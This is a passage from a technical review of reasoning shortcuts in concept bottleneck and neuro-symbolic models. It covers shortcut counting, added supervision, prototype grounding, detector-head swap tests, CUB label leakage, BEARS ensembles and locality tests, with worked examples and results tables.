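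Only 4 of the 27 maps fit the labels from both rules. A clear road gives "go" under both rules, and a red light alone gives "stop" under the first and "go" under the second, so the model must report each of these correctly. The last two rows of the table give "stop" under both rules, so the model can report each of them as either one, which allows 2 × 2 maps. In all four maps, "pedestrian" is always right, and "red light" can be wrong only when a pedestrian is in view. Neither rule would reveal that error, but it would matter if the operator later used the symbols to record how often the ambulance passed a red light.

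Other uses of the symbols can fail even when the model's labels are correct. Engineers sometimes use automated reasoning to prove that a network has a property, such as always stopping for pedestrians. If they define the property with a faulty "pedestrian" symbol, a valid proof may be about something other than pedestrians. The overview also describes a model that later learns a rule about stop signs. Its "red light" symbol already covers several reasons to stop, so further training may make it cover stop signs too.

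### Counting shortcuts before training

In their 2023 analysis, Marconato and colleagues gave a general formula for the counts above. With the intended map subtracted, the number of shortcuts is

Σ_α 1[f(α(c)) = f(c) for every c in the training data] − 1.

The sum runs over every map the detector could learn, and the bracket is 1 if the map preserves all the labels and 0 otherwise. If the training data contain every combination and the detector can learn any map, each label multiplies the number of valid maps by M^M, where M is the number of vectors that produce that label. The driving task has one vector for "go" and three for "stop", so it has 1¹ × 3³ = 27 valid maps.

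The formula shows that the number of shortcuts depends heavily on the rules. Take two yes-or-no concepts, c₁ and c₂, each worth 0 or 1. If the label is 2c₁ + c₂, the four combinations give four different labels and there are no shortcuts. If the label says whether the two concepts differ (the XOR function), each label has two combinations, so there are 2² × 2² = 16 valid maps, 15 of which are shortcuts. Using the same detector for both concepts leaves only one shortcut, which maps every 0 to 1 and every 1 to 0.

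Larger tasks have too many maps to list. Two yes-or-no concepts allow 256 maps, three allow about 16.8 million and four about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. In 2024, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues released a counting tool, countrss, as part of rsbench, their benchmark suite of shortcut-prone tasks. As the overview explains, countrss represents each map as a grid of zeros and ones. A 1 in the row for true pedestrians and the column for "red light" means that the model reports a red light when it is shown a pedestrian. The tool generates a logical formula that only the label-preserving grids satisfy, and a solver estimates the number of solutions. The estimate is close to the true count with high probability. The method assumes that the detector processes each object separately. Without that assumption, the formula would be far too large for current solvers.

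Often a developer needs to know only whether any shortcut exists. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) treat this question as a puzzle whose constraints are the model's rules, and use a logic solver to search for any solution other than the intended one. In one example, four images show the digits 0 to 3. The values for the first and last images must add up to 3, as must those for the middle two. If every image has a different value, eight assignments fit, because the model can swap the values within either pair, or exchange the pairs, without changing any sum.

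These exchanges are symmetries of the constraints, meaning rearrangements that keep every constraint true. Takemura and colleagues prove that swapping any two values must break a rule if a task is shortcut-free, but that passing this check does not guarantee that the task is shortcut-free. Suppose three images show 0, 1 and 2, and the rule is that each value is one more than the previous value, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two values breaks the rule. But a model could still read the images as 1, 2, 0 or 2, 0, 1 and satisfy it, because both readings shift all three values around the cycle together.

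Their main results assume that a model gives different digits different values, but a real network may give two digits the same value. In a small task called MNIST-Half, the model learns the digits 0 to 4 from the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. Only the intended assignment fits these sums if all the values differ. If digits can share a value, two other assignments also fit, one of which reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3. A developer who wants a guarantee about an ordinary network should have the solver search for assignments with shared values too.

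Some tasks will be out of reach even with a good solver. One example proves that a shortcut exists, but proving that none exists can require ruling out an enormous number of maps, and counting the shortcuts is harder still. Takemura and colleagues show that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, which means no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

These checks need the rules and a list of the concept combinations in the training data, but no trained model. They show whether a task allows a false symbol, but not whether a particular model has one. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues proved in 2025 that if the count is zero, every model with maximum likelihood has the right concepts, provided that a model becomes less certain of the label when it splits its probability between combinations with different labels. Common probabilistic heads meet this condition,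 but real training only approaches maximum likelihood.

The maps above give one definite combination for each scene, but a model can also split its probability between combinations. It might give "pedestrian only" and "red light only" a probability of 50% each, and since both require a stop, the label would still be certain. Marconato and colleagues show that two label-preserving maps are enough to create infinitely many such mixtures in principle. Many detectors cannot represent these mixtures because they score each concept independently. If both symbols score 0.5, there is a chance that neither is present, so the probability of stopping is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. To make "stop" certain, at least one score must be 1. This helps explain why models are so confident about symbols they have confused. Training several copies can reveal the ambiguity if the copies learn different meanings, as the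 next section discusses.

### When the head is learned too

In an ordinary CBM, the head adapts to whatever the detector outputs, so correct labels alone reveal even less about the symbols. In the driving task, the detector can map a clear road to any of the four symbol combinations, as long as it maps each of the three scenes where the car must stop to one of the other three. This allows 4 × 27 = 108 maps that give perfect labels with a suitable head. One of them inverts both symbols, so a clear road switches on "pedestrian" and "red light", and the head learns to output "go" when both are on.

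A learned head allows shortcuts under rules that would otherwise prevent them. With the label 2c₁ + c₂, a fixed head allows only the intended map, but a learned head can undo any of the 4! = 24 one-to-one rearrangements of the four concept combinations. Eight of these do no more than swap the two names or invert symbols, which someone with a few annotations could correct by renaming. The other 16 mix the concepts. For example, one symbol might be on exactly when the two concepts differ, so neither of the original concept names would fit it.

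Marconato and colleagues make a similar point about training without concept labels and matching the symbols to annotated concepts afterwards. Matching works if the model has learned the right concepts under the wrong names, but it cannot separate concepts that the model has merged. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues call the combined errors of a detector and a learned head "joint reasoning shortcuts". Their 2025 guarantee also covers this case if the count includes the joint shortcuts. A standard CBM avoids much of the difficulty by training on concept annotations.

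### What breaks the tie

Additional information helps to the extent that it distinguishes between maps that the original labels cannot. The table shows how many of the 60 assignments for 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 remain possible when such information is added to the training set.

| Added information | Assignments left |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Different digits must have different values | 36 |
| Which digit in each pair is larger | 15 |
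| One concept label (this image is a 4) | 6 |
| The product of each pair | 4 |
| The product, and which digit is larger | 1 |
| Two concept labels, one from each pair | 1 |

A developer can impose the condition in the second row by requiring the model to reconstruct the image from its symbols. A model that reads both 2 and 5 as 4 could not reconstruct both digits correctly from that symbol. This requirement needs no annotations, but it leaves every one-to-one mistake in place. In the driving task, it would leave six of the 27 maps, including the swap. Reconstructing a street scene from a handful of symbols is also impractical.

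Training on several tasks with the same concepts can be powerful, but the choice of tasks matters. A model trained on both the sum and the product can still swap 4 with 5, or 2 with 3, without changing either result, although the overview presents the two tasks together as enough to determine all four digits. Asking which digit is larger rules out those swaps, but combining that task with the sum alone leaves 15 assignments.

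Developers can also add rules. For the driving task, they might specify that red and green lights are never on together. A model that outputs "red light" for every pedestrian will then break the rule when someone crosses in front of a green light, as long as it also detects the green light correctly. A more flexible detector could still confuse pedestrians with red lights whenever no green light is in view. Developers can't add rules for addition, because any extra constraint would change the arithmetic.

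Concept labels address the problem directly, but a very flexible detector may need many of them. If annotators label only scenes with a pedestrian and no red light, 9 of the 27 driving maps remain. Adding labels for scenes with a red light and no pedestrian leaves 3, and ruling out the last wrong maps also requires labels for scenes that contain both. For the 21 concepts of BDD-OIA, the worst case would require labelling about two million combinations. A network that recognises pedestrians the same way with and without a red light would need far fewer labels, but this ability comes from the network and its training rather than from the labels.

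Choosing which images to annotate can also reduce the number of labels needed. Takemura and colleagues analyse a procedure that asks a person for the true value of one image at a time. In their example with eight possible assignments, learning that the first image shows 0 leaves two assignments, and learning that the second shows 1 leaves only the intended one. With r possible values and k shortcuts, any strategy needs at least log_r(k + 1) questions, rounded up, to guarantee identifying the intended assignment. That minimum is two in this example. In the worst case, the person must label every image whose value is in doubt. These bounds assume that the model reads each kind of image consistently, so one answer settles the value of every image of that kind.

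### One labelled example per concept

Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, tested how far a single labelled image of each concept can go. Their method, Soft-PNet, starts with that image and slightly altered copies of it. A network converts each image into a list of numbers, and the average list for a concept is its prototype. The method judges a new image by its distance from each prototype:

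p(c | x) ∝ exp(−‖h(x) − z_c‖²),

where h(x) is the list for the new image and z_c is the prototype of concept c. The final labels come in through a stored collection of combinations that the rules allow. For two digits with the sum 10, for example, nine pairs are possible. The method gives the most weight to the pairs that best match the prototypes and trains the network towards the weighted result.

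The table compares Soft-PNet with two earlier methods. SoftG searches the allowed combinations without labelled examples of the concepts. PNet+SL uses prototypes and a loss that penalises combinations the rules forbid. Each figure is an average over ten training runs.

| Task | Method | One labelled example per concept | Symbols correct | Labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Sudoku | SoftG | No | 31.8% | 75.8% |
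| Visual Sudoku | PNet+SL | Yes | 98.8% | 91.2% |
| Visual Sudoku | Soft-PNet | Yes | 98.6% | 89.8% |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | SoftG | No | 27.3% | 5.1% |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | PNet+SL | Yes | 85.4% | 73.8% |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | Soft-PNet | Yes | 96.4% | 93.0% |
| Kand-Logic | PNet+SL | Yes | 91.5% | 83.8% |
| Kand-Logic | Soft-PNet | Yes | 90.3% | 81.6% |

Visual Sudoku is the clearest example of the gap between labels and symbols. The model is given a four-by-four board of handwritten digits and classifies it as a valid or invalid Sudoku. Validity depends only on which digits are the same, so a model can rename the four digits in any of 4! = 24 ways and still classify every board correctly. A model that used one of these renamings at random would identify 25% of the digits correctly on average. SoftG identifies 31.8%, which is not far above that. It also classifies only 75.8% of the boards correctly,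 so renaming cannot be its only problem.

On MNIST-EvenOdd, the models trained on sums of two even or two odd digits and were tested on sums of an even and an odd digit. Galván-López and colleagues describe SoftG's failure as a reasoning shortcut. Only 5.1% of its test sums were right, so this is not a case of correct answers with wrong symbols. It is closer to the ambulance example, where the fault becomes visible once conditions change. Labelled examples helped a great deal, but not in every run. PNet+SL's label accuracy had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, compared with 12 for Soft-PNet. The researchers attribute PNet+SL's variation to some runs ending in shortcuts.

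The evidence is weaker on which part of Soft-PNet is responsible for its results. The researchers removed one component at a time on the Sudoku task and concluded that the prototypes mattered most. Without them, accuracy on the boards fell from 89.8% to 59.9%, but the model still read 90.0% of the digits correctly. A model with no information about the digits' names should not do so well, so this version presumably still learned from the labelled images in some other way. Keeping only one candidate combination per example instead of several lowered accuracy more, to 73.0% on the digits and 50.6% on the boards. The comparison with SoftG is better evidence that the labelled examples matter, since both methods that had them read nearly every digit.

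A few examples can replace thousands of annotations only if the network represents images of the same concept close together and far from other concepts. Under that assumption, according to the overview, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) proved that one labelled prototype per concept reduces the number of definite shortcuts as much as full concept supervision does. Handwritten digits fit the assumption well because each digit has a typical shape and fills its own image, whereas a pedestrian in a driving scene may occupy a few pixels beside a parked van. In the overview's summary of published results, both prototypes and full concept supervision prevented all shortcuts on the arithmetic and geometric tasks, but neither did on the real driving scenes of BDD-OIA.

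## Can independently trained copies reveal unreliable symbols?

When several ways of assigning meanings to symbols fit the labels equally well, two copies of a model trained from different random starting settings may learn different ones. If the copies assign different symbols to the same image, at least one copy must be wrong, and a developer can detect this without knowing the true concepts.

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez built a test for CBMs on this idea. They train several copies with the same list of concepts, attach one copy's detector to another copy's head, and measure how far label accuracy falls. Accuracy should fall only slightly if "grey legs" means grey legs in both copies, but if each copy encodes the label in its concept scores differently, the new head will decode them incorrectly.

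### Swapping detectors and heads

Write g_b for the detector of copy b and f_a for the head of copy a. The swapped model is

h_{b→a}(x) = f_a(g_b(x)).

The test compares its accuracy with that of copy a in its original form, either as a difference (the swap drop) or as a ratio (the relative retention):

Δ_{b→a} = Acc_{a→a} − Acc_{b→a}

ρ_{b→a} = Acc_{b→a} / Acc_{a→a}

Two copies of the driving model with learned heads can both be right on every image even if they use their symbols differently. Suppose copy A uses "pedestrian" and "red light" as intended, while copy B has inverted both symbols and its head has adapted to them. If we attach B's detector to A's head, the car stops on a clear road because the detector produces both symbols. The car drives on when a pedestrian and a red light are both present, because the detector produces neither symbol. It still stops when only one of the two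 is present. If the four kinds of scene are equally common, accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

The opposite swap, with A's detector and B's head, also gives 50%, so the drop does not show which copy is at fault. To find out, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez compare each detector's symbols with concept annotations and feed the annotated values directly into each head.

The test used artificial scenes, each containing one circle, square or triangle in one of three colours and two sizes, on the left or right. Ten yes-or-no concepts describe these properties. The label is one of five classes and depends on shape and colour. The table shows averages for five jointly trained copies at three settings of λ, the weight on the concept loss.

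| λ | Label accuracy with own head | With another copy's head | Symbols that match the annotations | Head's accuracy on true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% | 33.8% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% | 23.3% |

Ordinary accuracy does not reveal unreliable symbols. At λ = 0.01, every copy works almost perfectly with its own head, but swapped pairs do about as well as random guessing among five classes. The swapped results also vary widely, with a standard deviation of 24.5 percentage points. The researchers attribute this to each copy scrambling the symbols in its own way, so that a few pairs happen to match while most do not.

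A detector that never fires would agree with the annotations 60% of the time, because every scene has exactly one shape, colour, size and position, so 4 of the 10 concepts are present and 6 are absent. The paper describes 51.6% agreement as essentially chance, but 60% is the right baseline. At both of the lower settings of λ, the trained detectors agreed with the annotations less often than that. Balanced accuracy, which averages a detector's accuracy on images with the concept and on images without it, would give a detector that never fires only 50%.

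### A small drop on bird photographs

The result was very different on CUB, the bird dataset, where five copies jointly trained with λ = 1 identified 70.7% of the birds with their own heads and 70.2% with the other copies' heads. The average drop across the 20 swapped pairs was 0.49 points.

The standard deviation of that drop, 2.65 points, is large relative to the drop itself mostly because of one weak detector, which reached only 67.5% with its own head, while the others reached between 71.2% and 71.8%. Attaching this detector to a stronger copy's head produces a drop of more than four points, and giving its head a better detector produces a gain. Keeping each detector fixed and changing only the head is more informative. Each of the five detectors then loses between 0.3 and 0.8 points on average, and all five did best with their own heads. The detectors and heads therefore seem to have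 adapted to each other, but only very slightly.

A model can also pass the swap test if its heads ignore which symbols fire. For example, if one species usually has many concepts present, a head might learn to recognize it from the number of active symbols alone. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez check for this with two permutation tests that feed annotated concept values into a frozen head. The first randomly reassigns the concepts to the head's inputs, so the value for "grey legs" might go to the input for "curved beak". The second keeps each concept at its own input but shuffles its values among the images. This preserves how common each concept is but breaks up the combinations that belong to individual birds.

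Both kinds of shuffling reduced the heads' accuracy from 98–100% to about 0.5%, which is chance for 200 species. In 1,000 random shuffles, accuracy almost never came near the original figure (p < 0.002). The heads clearly depend on which symbols are on. However, the first test rearranges all 112 concepts at once, so it could miss a pair that the head treats alike, such as "pedestrian" and "red light" in the driving model. Neither test involves the detector, so a head can pass both even if the symbols it receives respond to the wrong things.

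The researchers tested the detectors separately and counted a concept as unreliable if its balanced accuracy was below 0.6 or if a permutation test could not distinguish its detections from chance. None of the 112 concepts met either condition, and the average balanced accuracy was 0.91. The 0.6 threshold is lenient, since a detector could be wrong on four images in ten and still pass. A more serious problem is what the annotations measure.

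### What every copy can learn from CUB's labels

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, prepared the version of CUB that most later studies use. The original annotations were noisy, so they replaced each image's labels with the majority vote for its species. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow receives the label "black wings". All training images of a species therefore have identical concept labels, whatever is visible in the photograph.

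Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez use the 112 concepts from this version, and their results suggest they also use its species-level labels. Their heads identify up to 99.5% of the birds from the annotated concepts alone. When Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the original image-by-image annotations of the same concepts, the best one identified only 37.5%.

With species-level labels, a detector can score perfectly without detecting any of the concepts, by recognising the species and returning that species' list. If all five copies do this, their lists will be the same because they come from the same labels, so exchanging the heads does not reduce performance. Balanced accuracy is perfect, and the heads pass both permutation tests because they do depend on which symbols are on. Yet "grey legs" would fire for a bird of a grey-legged species even when a branch hides its legs, and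 would stay off for an unusual bird with visible grey legs if its species' list does not include them.

The agreement figures suggest that the real detectors behave partly like this. Their symbols matched the annotations 95.7% of the time. Saralajew and colleagues found that the species-level labels match the image-by-image annotations for only about 82% of image–concept pairs. They conclude that a detector can score well above 82% only by predicting what is typical of the species, including concepts that are not visible. A single crowd worker annotated each image, so some of the mismatch is human error. But counting only the annotations the worker was certain about raised the match to just 84% or so.

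Saralajew and colleagues also built a model that computes each concept score from a single small patch of the photograph, so every score can be traced to its source. They measured how often that patch was close to the body part that the concept describes. With species-level labels, it was close for 80% of head concepts and 18% of body concepts. With image-by-image labels, the figures were 59% and 46%. The head is often the best clue to a bird's species, so under species-level labels the model had learned to use it for concepts about the body, wings and tail. The detectors in the swap test have a different design, so this is only indirect evidence about them, but it shows that the labels themselves can lead a model to rely on a cue that every copy could share.

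The copies also shared more than their labels. All the detectors started from the same kind of network, already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and were then trained on the same birds. Different random seeds can produce different arbitrary codes but are less likely to change which visual cue is easiest to learn. Some leakage will also remain after a swap, because every copy may be more confident about the legs of wading birds.

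Koh and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that models relying on spurious correlations can still have high concept accuracy if the validation images are skewed. Their other dataset would suit the swap test better. It contains 36,369 knee X-rays, each annotated separately for ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Two patients with the same grade of arthritis can have different concept labels, so a detector cannot simply infer the grade and derive the labels from it.

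The CUB experiment also includes no model known to leak, so its small swap drop is hard to interpret. On the artificial scenes, leakage appeared only at λ = 0.1 and 0.01, and Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez ran CUB only at λ = 1. Koh and colleagues used λ = 0.01 for their joint model on CUB, as did Margeloiu and colleagues in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*. But these settings may be closer than they appear. Koh and colleagues add up the losses of all 112 concepts, so their 0.01 is equivalent to a weight of 1.12 on the average loss.

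### Five detectors and one bird

Averages over a whole dataset can hide symbols that fail on particular images. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez therefore also measure how much the copies disagree about each symbol on each image. If detector m gives a concept the probability p_m, and p̄ is the average over M detectors, the total uncertainty splits into two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(p_m) + [H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(p_m)]

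Here H is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome. The first part is the average uncertainty within each detector, which researchers call aleatoric uncertainty and usually attribute to noise, such as a blurred photograph. The part in brackets is the disagreement between detectors, called epistemic uncertainty. If five detectors all give a probability of 0.5, the aleatoric uncertainty is high and the epistemic uncertainty is zero.

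One test image shows a Groove-billed Ani, a black bird with a heavy beak. The five detectors gave "grey legs" probabilities of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99, so two rated grey legs as almost certain, two as very unlikely, and one as slightly more likely than not. The average probability is 0.52, which has an entropy of 0.69 in natural-logarithm units. The detectors' own entropies average 0.22, and the remaining 0.47 measures their disagreement. That is about two-thirds of the maximum for a yes-or-no symbol, which is 0.69, although the paper calls it almost maximal.

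To test whether this affects the label, the researchers replaced the "grey legs" score in every copy with the average, 0.52, and left the other scores unchanged. Disagreement about the species fell by 0.18, one of the largest effects of any single symbol in the experiment. The model identified the bird as a Shiny Cowbird, another dark species, and gave the correct species a probability of about 20%. The researchers conclude that the leg symbol flipped the prediction. The replacement shows that the leg score contributed to the disagreement, but not that the correct leg colour would have produced the correct species.

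The detectors also disagree about "all-purpose bill", with probabilities of 0.03, 0.42, 0.95, 0.03 and 0.93. The two that give this beak shape a high probability also give grey legs a high probability, and the two that give it a low probability do the same for grey legs. Legs and beaks are separate parts of the bird, so it is odd that their probabilities rise and fall together so closely. One possible explanation is that each detector favours a species and outputs the concepts listed for it. A single image is not enough to test this, but a developer could check whether the probabilities of unrelated symbols also rise and fall together across the whole test set.

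Across all the test images, the more the copies disagreed about the species, the less likely the prediction was to be right (a rank correlation of −0.46). Disagreement about symbols had a correlation of 0.93 with disagreement about species. Averaging the five detectors also raised accuracy to 77.6%. However, disagreement can reveal only mistakes on which the copies differ. If all five had given "grey legs" a probability of 0.99 because they recognised the species, the measured disagreement would have been zero.

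### Training one detector with several heads

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez also propose multi-head training to prevent private codes from forming. This method trains one detector together with five heads and uses the average of the heads' losses as the label loss, so a code that helps only one head has less influence on the detector.

Because the heads are linear, training them on the same scores would lead them all to the same solution. To keep them different, the method sets a random 20% of the concept scores to zero, choosing separately for each head and each batch of images. This also makes it harder for a head to rely on one symbol or on the total number of active symbols.

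A second method, reliability-aware training, starts from the multi-head model and continues training with a penalty. For each image i and concept k, it computes a weight

ω_ik = (1 − r_k) + β U_ik,

where r_k is the concept's balanced accuracy on validation images, U_ik is the disagreement between copies about that symbol on that image, and β sets the importance of disagreement (1 in these experiments). The penalty is this weight multiplied by how strongly the label loss responds to a small change in the score. For a concept with the average balanced accuracy of 0.91 and a disagreement of 0.03, the weight is 0.12. With the disagreement seen for the ani's legs, it would be 0.56, so relying on that score would cost nearly five times as much.

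The table compares the methods on the artificial scenes at λ = 0.1. All three had perfect label accuracy with their own heads.

| Training | Label accuracy with another copy's head | Symbols that match the annotations | Head's accuracy on true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, one head | 26.1% | 56.6% | 33.8% |
| Multi-head | 48.6% | 62.3% | 48.2% |
| Reliability-aware | 50.5% | 62.3% | 55.7% |

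Both methods roughly doubled the accuracy of swapped pairs, but the symbols matched the annotations only 62.3% of the time, 2.3 points more than a detector that never fires. The copies became more compatible with one another without learning symbols that a reader could trust. The last column is more encouraging because it suggests that the heads moved towards the intended meanings. The penalty raised that figure without improving the symbols, presumably because it changed which symbols the heads relied on. At λ = 0.01 the gains were smaller, and swapped accuracy reached only 29.5%.

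Raising λ to 1 completely solved the problem on these scenes, and it needs no more annotations than the new methods do. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez say developers might still want a lower λ, for example because concept labels can be wrong or because a word such as "large" or "damaged" can mean different things in different tasks. The new methods may help in such cases, but the experiments did not include any. On CUB, multi-head training gave 71.4% accuracy, slightly above joint training, and the reliability penalty lowered it to 69.2%. Neither method directly discourages a detector from recognising the species and outputting the attributes listed for it, because the species is a useful cue for every head.

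### Copies that train to disagree

The swap test does not work for neuro-symbolic models with fixed rules. Every copy has the same head, so attaching copy b's detector to copy a's head recreates copy b. Two driving models with opposite meanings for "pedestrian" and "red light" would both keep perfect accuracy after the swap.

A developer can compare the symbols directly instead. In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues suggest training several models to high label accuracy and checking whether their detectors agree. Disagreement is a sign of shortcuts, but agreement does not rule them out, because copies can learn the same wrong assignment.

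This seems to happen often. The three assignments that fit the sums in the digit task MNIST-Half give the same values to 0 and 1 but three different values to each of the digits 2, 3 and 4. If five copies chose among the assignments at random, they would all agree one time in 81, and their average would usually be visibly unsure about these digits. In *BEARS*, Marconato and colleagues tested whether ordinary ensembles of copies become unsure in this way. They measured calibration error, the average gap between how confident a model is about its concepts and how often it is right, where 0 is perfect. The table covers three neuro-symbolic architectures on MNIST-Half and one on the real driving scenes of BDD-OIA.

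| Task | Architecture | Single model | Standard ensemble | BEARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half | DeepProbLog | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| MNIST-Half | Semantic Loss | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| MNIST-Half | Logic Tensor Networks | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| BDD-OIA | DeepProbLog | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

Standard ensembles barely helped, which suggests that their members mostly learned the same shortcut. BEARS trains its members one at a time and rewards each new one for disagreeing with the rest. Member t maximises

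log p_t(y | x) + γ₁ KL(p_t(c | x) ‖ p̄(c | x)) + γ₂ H(p_t(c | x)),

where p̄ is the average of all the members so far, including the new one, and γ₁ and γ₂ are weights that the developer chooses. The first term rewards correct labels. The second rewards concept predictions that differ from the average, and the third rewards uncertainty within the new member.

Suppose the first member reads every 2 as a 3. A second member that does the same gets nothing from the second term. One that reads 2 correctly, and adjusts 3 and 4 so that the sums still work, gets log 2, the maximum for a second member. Changing the reading of 0 would not help either member, because the sum 0 + 0 = 0 would then come out wrong. The average of the two is therefore uncertain for 2, 3 and 4 and certain for 0, while every sum stays correct. Averaging several detectors that each give definite readings can produce this result,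 which is often impossible for a single detector that scores each concept independently.

In the experiment, the BEARS ensemble was uncertain about every digit except 0. For the digit 1, this looks like a false alarm, since the sum 0 + 1 = 1 determines its value, as the paper's appendix notes. In theory, reaching maximum uncertainty could take as many members as there are assignments that fit, or 27 for the simple driving rule. Marconato and colleagues found that 5 to 10 members were enough for large improvements. The computation needed for training grows in proportion to the number of members.

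The uncertainty BEARS reports can show a developer where annotations are most needed, though BEARS does not correct any symbols itself. The researchers tested this on a puzzle with coloured shapes, starting with ten annotated red squares and then requesting labels for the objects the model was least certain about. With BEARS, concept accuracy passed 90% after 50 requests. Choosing objects by a single model's uncertainty worked no better than choosing them at random, and accuracy levelled off at about 75% with both methods.

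Agreement between members trained to disagree is stronger evidence than agreement between ordinary copies, because the training has searched for alternatives. But BEARS measures disagreement only on the training images, so it cannot distinguish a detector for wings from a detector for blue if wings always appear against blue sky in those images.

### Access to copies and their parts

The swap test uses only the models' outputs (concept scores and predicted labels), not their weights or hidden activations. But it requires training more copies, which for a CBM normally means having the concept annotations and the training procedure, and feeding one copy's scores into another copy's head. Measuring the swap drop then takes labelled test images but no further concept annotations. Disagreement between detectors is easier to measure because it needs only the copies' scores on the same images.

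Concept embedding models cannot be split cleanly at the displayed symbols, because their heads take hidden vectors as input. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez leave these models to future work.

A customer of a remote service cannot retrain the service's model but could, in principle, carry out half of the test. If the service displays a score for every concept, a customer with a suitable dataset could train a separate CBM with the same concept list and feed the service's scores into the new model's head. Poor accuracy would suggest that the service's symbols do not have their usual meanings, although differences in the training images could also cause it. Good accuracy would be less informative if both models had learned from species-level labels, because the customer's head would then work as well as the service's with a concept list copied from the species.

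## Can changing the input show what a symbol responds to?

Copies of a model that share a mistake will agree with one another, but a suitably altered image can still expose the mistake. A symbol should change when someone alters the thing it refers to and leaves the rest of the image alone, and it should stay the same when someone alters only other things.

The driving model from the first section fails both tests. Painting the traffic light out of a photograph of a pedestrian crossing in front of a red light leaves "red light" on, so something else in the scene must be enough to trigger it. Painting the pedestrian out of a photograph with no traffic light turns "red light" off, so the pedestrian was the cause. Both tests need only the model's outputs on images the tester chooses.

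A tester needs to try both altering the surroundings and removing the named thing, because a symbol that never changed would pass every test of the first kind, and a symbol that switched off at any disturbance would pass every test of the second. Information leakage is harder to catch this way. Altering everything except the legs might move the leaking "grey legs" score from earlier by only 0.04, and an unrelated black patch can easily move a score by more than that.

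### Testing concept regions

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to CBMs in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* They define a concept's region as the smallest part of the input sufficient to determine the concept, such as the tail for "tail colour". They measure how far a concept's score moves under three kinds of change.

The adversarial measure keeps the region fixed and searches for the change to the other pixels that moves the score the most:

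max |g(x′)_j − g(x)_j|, over all x′ that match x inside the region of concept j.

The result, averaged over concepts, is 0 if nothing outside the region can affect the scores and 1 if changes outside it can move them from one extreme to the other. Raman and colleagues call this "locality leakage", which differs from the information leakage discussed earlier. Their search follows the detector's gradients, so it needs access to the model's internals.

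The in-distribution measure compares an unedited image with others in the dataset that have the same true value for the concept, and records the largest difference between their scores. It therefore requires concept annotations. The masking measure covers part of the image with a uniform colour, and compares the effect of hiding the concept's own region with that of hiding another concept's region.

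The researchers first used artificial images containing one, two, four or eight shapes, each a square or a triangle. They chose each shape independently, so detectors could not learn to infer one shape from another. Detectors with three to seven layers all reached perfect accuracy on both concepts and labels. Yet adversarial changes outside the region moved the scores by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 for seven-layer detectors. Depth seemed to be the main cause, because seven-layer detectors still scored 1.0 when the researchers held the number of parameters or the receptive field (the area of the image that can affect a feature) constant. A simpler type of network did not show this pattern.

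Carefully chosen small changes can mislead most neural networks, and the adversarial measure partly reflects that weakness. These figures therefore don't mean that "left square" normally responds to the shape on the right. The masking results on real photographs are better evidence of what the symbols normally respond to.

For CUB, the researchers placed a black mask over one body part at a time. For COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with concepts such as "bowl" and "spoon", they blacked out the box around an object. The table shows the average change in a concept's score. ProbCBM is a variant that represents each concept as a probability distribution over vectors.

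| Dataset | Model | Concept's own region hidden | Another concept's region hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB | Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CUB | Concept embedding model | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| CUB | ProbCBM | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| COCO | CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO | Concept embedding model | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| COCO | ProbCBM | 0.024 | 0.008 |

On CUB, hiding the tail affected a tail concept hardly more than hiding another part of the bird. The gap was wider on COCO, probably because a bowl can appear with or without a spoon, whereas a bird's species largely determines all its parts. In *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a similar deletion test on label-free CBMs. According to Saralajew and colleagues, concept scores in earlier models of this kind kept 87–90% of their value after the concept's region was removed.

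### Which training choices helped

More varied training data helped most clearly. Raman and colleagues trained detectors on 25% to 100% of the concept combinations in each dataset. With half the combinations, the in-distribution measure fell to 0.06 on the eight-shape images and to 0.14 on CUB and COCO.

They also prove that correlated concepts make it possible to detect a concept without using its region at all. Suppose a model already detects several concepts perfectly, and s of them are clues to another concept. Each clue occurs in at least a share β of the images, and when it occurs, it gives the right value for the other concept with probability at least 1 − α. A detector that uses only these clues can then have an error rate of at most

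α + (1 − β)^s,

where the second term treats the clues as independent. With five clues that each occur in half of the images and are right 95% of the time, the limit is 0.05 + 0.5⁵, or about 8%. A developer who saw 92% accuracy on "tail colour" could not tell whether the detector used the tail.

Shallower detectors did better on the adversarial measure, but most changes to the training procedure did not help much. Detectors trained long enough to reach perfect concept accuracy scored at least 0.9. Penalising large weights lowered the measure to 0.5, but accuracy also fell. Adversarial training, which adds deliberately misleading images during training, left the measure between 0.6 and 0.9.

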